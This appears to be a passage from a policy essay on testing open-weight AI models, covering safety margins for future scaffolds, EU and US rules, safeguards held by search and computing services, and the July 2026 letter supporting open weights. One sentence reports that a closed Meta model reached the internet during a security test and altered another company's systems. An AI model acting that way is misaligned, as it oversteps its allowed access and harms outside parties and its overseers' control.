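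The margin matters even when a model scores zero. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks to the highest level. If those tasks are a fair sample of similar ones, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and a fourfold increase in the odds would raise that to about 23%. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes both bad luck in the test and a large improvement in software. The scaffold in *Darwin Gödel Machine* also started out simple, so a model that already has good software would probably gain less.

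The funder Open Philanthropy warns that researchers don't yet understand how scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning will affect performance, so any single multiplier is a rough guess. Developers could instead publish a range, based on several older models and on tasks close to the misuse they worry about.

Repeat tests would show whether the margin was large enough. A new scaffold, a sharp fall in the price of computing or a much better search tool would each be a reason to test again. The weights could not be recalled after a bad result, but defenders would have a warning and developers could use the result to help decide about their next release.

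Before publishing the weights, a developer can also learn what tools outsiders might build later. *Open Technical Problems* recommends staged deployment, in which people get partial access first and the developer watches for unexpected uses. During that period, customers could connect the hosted model to their own scaffolds, and testers could measure how much those scaffolds add to its capability. Z.ai planned a delay of two weeks, which is probably too short for outsiders to build much.

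### RAND's review of current practice

Few developers of open-weight models seem to test them in a way that suits an open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing tests are largely designed for closed models and neglect the distinct risks of open ones.

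One paper proposes a numbered list of "proportional evaluation" practices. Only one of the 37 model families met the first four, and most met none.

The count describes how developers test their models, and a model that falls short isn't necessarily dangerous. It also weights every model family equally, so it doesn't show how much of the strongest open-weight capability went untested. But if most families met none of the practices, the gaps in testing go well beyond the lack of a margin for future tools.

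### What governments ask for

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says these are normally the most advanced models, but scaffolding can make a less advanced model pose such a risk too. The Commission's later guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is classed as posing systemic risk.

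Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's chapter on safety and security the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. Under the chapter's appendix on elicitation, developers should get as much out of a model in testing as relevant misusers could, and should test it with scaffolding and tools like the ones people will use with it.

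The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer could use that margin to allow for better tools. But many of the code's protections, such as filtering, monitoring and phased access, depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The duty to protect a model against theft ends when the developer releases it publicly.

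*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (May 2025) found significant gaps in how the Act and the code deal with open-weight models. It came out two months before the final code, so some of its criticisms may apply only to a draft. More demanding tests can also hold back innovation. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), Mougan, Lahav and colleagues describe the difficulty as managing risk effectively while avoiding this.

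In the United States, the main argument is whether open-weight models need an official review at all. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA, an agency that advises on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights immediately. It also wanted the government to encourage testing standards and, if appropriate, compel audits and disclosures.

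In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He uses Meta's models to argue that this makes little sense. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same tests. CAISI has tested some open-weight models anyway, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

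### Safeguards outside the weights

Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids its developer's monitoring but may still depend on other companies. Those companies could check customers or refuse requests, though each would see only part of what a customer was doing.

| Service | What it can see | How easily a misuser can replace it | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | Queries, the paying account and sometimes the pages opened | Fairly easily while many companies sell search; a private index is less complete and goes out of date | A record of what people research, including doctors and journalists |
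| Tool server, such as an MCP server | The calls it receives, but not the rest of the conversation | Easily if the tool is free software; much less easily if it supplies licensed data | More logins and refusals, and records of business data |
| Rented computing | Identity, payments and amount of use; the text only if the company inspects it | By moving to another company or country, or by running a smaller model at home | Identity checks; inspection would expose customers' private data |
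| Code sandbox | Programs, files and network connections | Very easily, by using another computer | Scans of private code and interruptions to legitimate security work |
| Account provider, such as an email service | Logins, messages and bulk activity | New accounts are often easy to open, but reaching a particular person may require a particular service | Monitoring of private messages and mistaken account closures |

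Code sandboxes seem to be the weakest place for a safeguard, because someone misusing a model can run free software that does the same job on their own computer. Search companies could prevent more misuse by refusing queries, especially when a task needs recent facts. Refusals might also help when a developer has filtered dangerous knowledge out of the weights, as in *Deep Ignorance*, though the person could still look for the same pages in an ordinary browser.

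A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers processes all of their text, so it can add filters much like those of a closed provider. Companies that rent out bare servers usually don't monitor what customers do on them, and requiring them to do so would affect hospitals, banks and everyone else who rents servers for confidential work.

No single company in the table would see a whole project. In a phishing campaign, the search company might see someone looking up a firm's staff, the sandbox provider might see a short program that sorts names, and the email service might see a polite message. All three are ordinary activities. The companies could detect more by combining their records, but that would create a detailed history of many innocent people's work.

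As with the filters on hosted models, most of the customers a search company flagged for misuse would probably be innocent, because misusers are rare. So the company could not close every flagged account, and checking them all by hand would be expensive.

Some of the strongest safeguards are on the victim's side, because a misuser can't choose who provides them. For example, a criminal can switch to another service to send phishing messages but can't change the one that filters the recipient's email. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger protection for power grids and other critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI. These measures work much the same whether the misuser has an open model, a closed one or none.

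Governments could also act against the sites that distribute the weights. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety review, and argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He quotes an objection from the journalist Tony Peng, who thinks copies would spread worldwide within minutes and a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy replies that pushing a model underground still makes it less attractive, as with other illegal goods. He accepts that US law can't easily reach suppliers abroad, so he proposes cooperation with China.

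Police will need some of these companies' records if criminals move to downloaded models. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, whose providers can see what customers do. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use of them becomes routine.

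Researchers could test these safeguards before governments require them. A team using an open-weight model could attempt harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, first with every service available and then with one service refusing its requests. The extra time and the drop in success would show how much protection that refusal provides. A similar trial with ordinary customers could count how many legitimate requests the service refuses by mistake.

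### The July 2026 letter and the replies

Much of the argument over open weights in July 2026 was about a ban, which the best-known participants on both sides opposed. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that the dispute followed news that some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google signed although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

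The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many outside teams look for faults and customers keep control of their data, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 after its own breach.

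In Anthropic's published reply, Dario Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. He also says the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

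The two sides disagree more about timing. The letter supports evaluation and red teaming but calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants tests to find dangerous capabilities before release. Waiting for harm avoids blocking a useful model because of a mistaken prediction, but by then nobody can withdraw the weights. Testing before release avoids that problem only if the testers use tools good enough to find the danger.

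Others object to any mandatory testing. David Sacks calls a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not accept the same limits. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that rules penalising open weights would let other countries take the lead in open models. Amodei's exemption for weaker models would shorten the queue, but it wouldn't resolve the objection about China unless China agreed to similar tests.

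The letter's signatories include companies that sell parts of the system layer, such as SerpApi and Perplexity (search), Browserbase (browsers), E2B (code sandboxes) and CoreWeave (rented computing). These companies profit when people build products around open weights, and they would pay much of the cost of safeguards outside the weights. The letter doesn't discuss such safeguards, so we can't tell from it whether the companies would support them.

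### Preparation time, marginal risk and small steps

Even if open-weight models eventually catch up, the lag can be useful because it gives defenders time to prepare, as in Project Glasswing. But it may be too short. Suppose defenders need one month to find the flaws in a program, two to fix them and three to get users to install the fixes. A five-month lag leaves them one month short. If a better scaffold lets an existing open-weight model catch up after three months, they are three months short.

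A lag of a few months between hosted and downloadable models helps defenders much less in biology, where Amodei expects a defence against a new virus to take years. Defenders could better estimate how much time they have if release tests used good tools, because lags measured with basic tools may overstate it.

Many people judge a release by its marginal risk instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of this approach. OpenAI used it in the model card for gpt-oss and concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The argument is sound within limits, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one is already available.

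Özcan and colleagues object that this makes the standard "a moving target". Small increases can then add up without any one release failing. They also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests, so the baseline can rise without anyone measuring it.

Developers could address both concerns by reporting two comparisons. The first would compare the new model with the best open-weight model already available, using the same current tools for both. If the difference were small, blocking this release alone would prevent little. The second would compare the new model with a fixed starting point, such as the best open-weight model and free tools of January 2026. If that difference were large, defences designed for the January systems would need to improve, even if no single release was responsible. Better scaffolds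 would also increase this second difference, even in months when nobody releases new weights.
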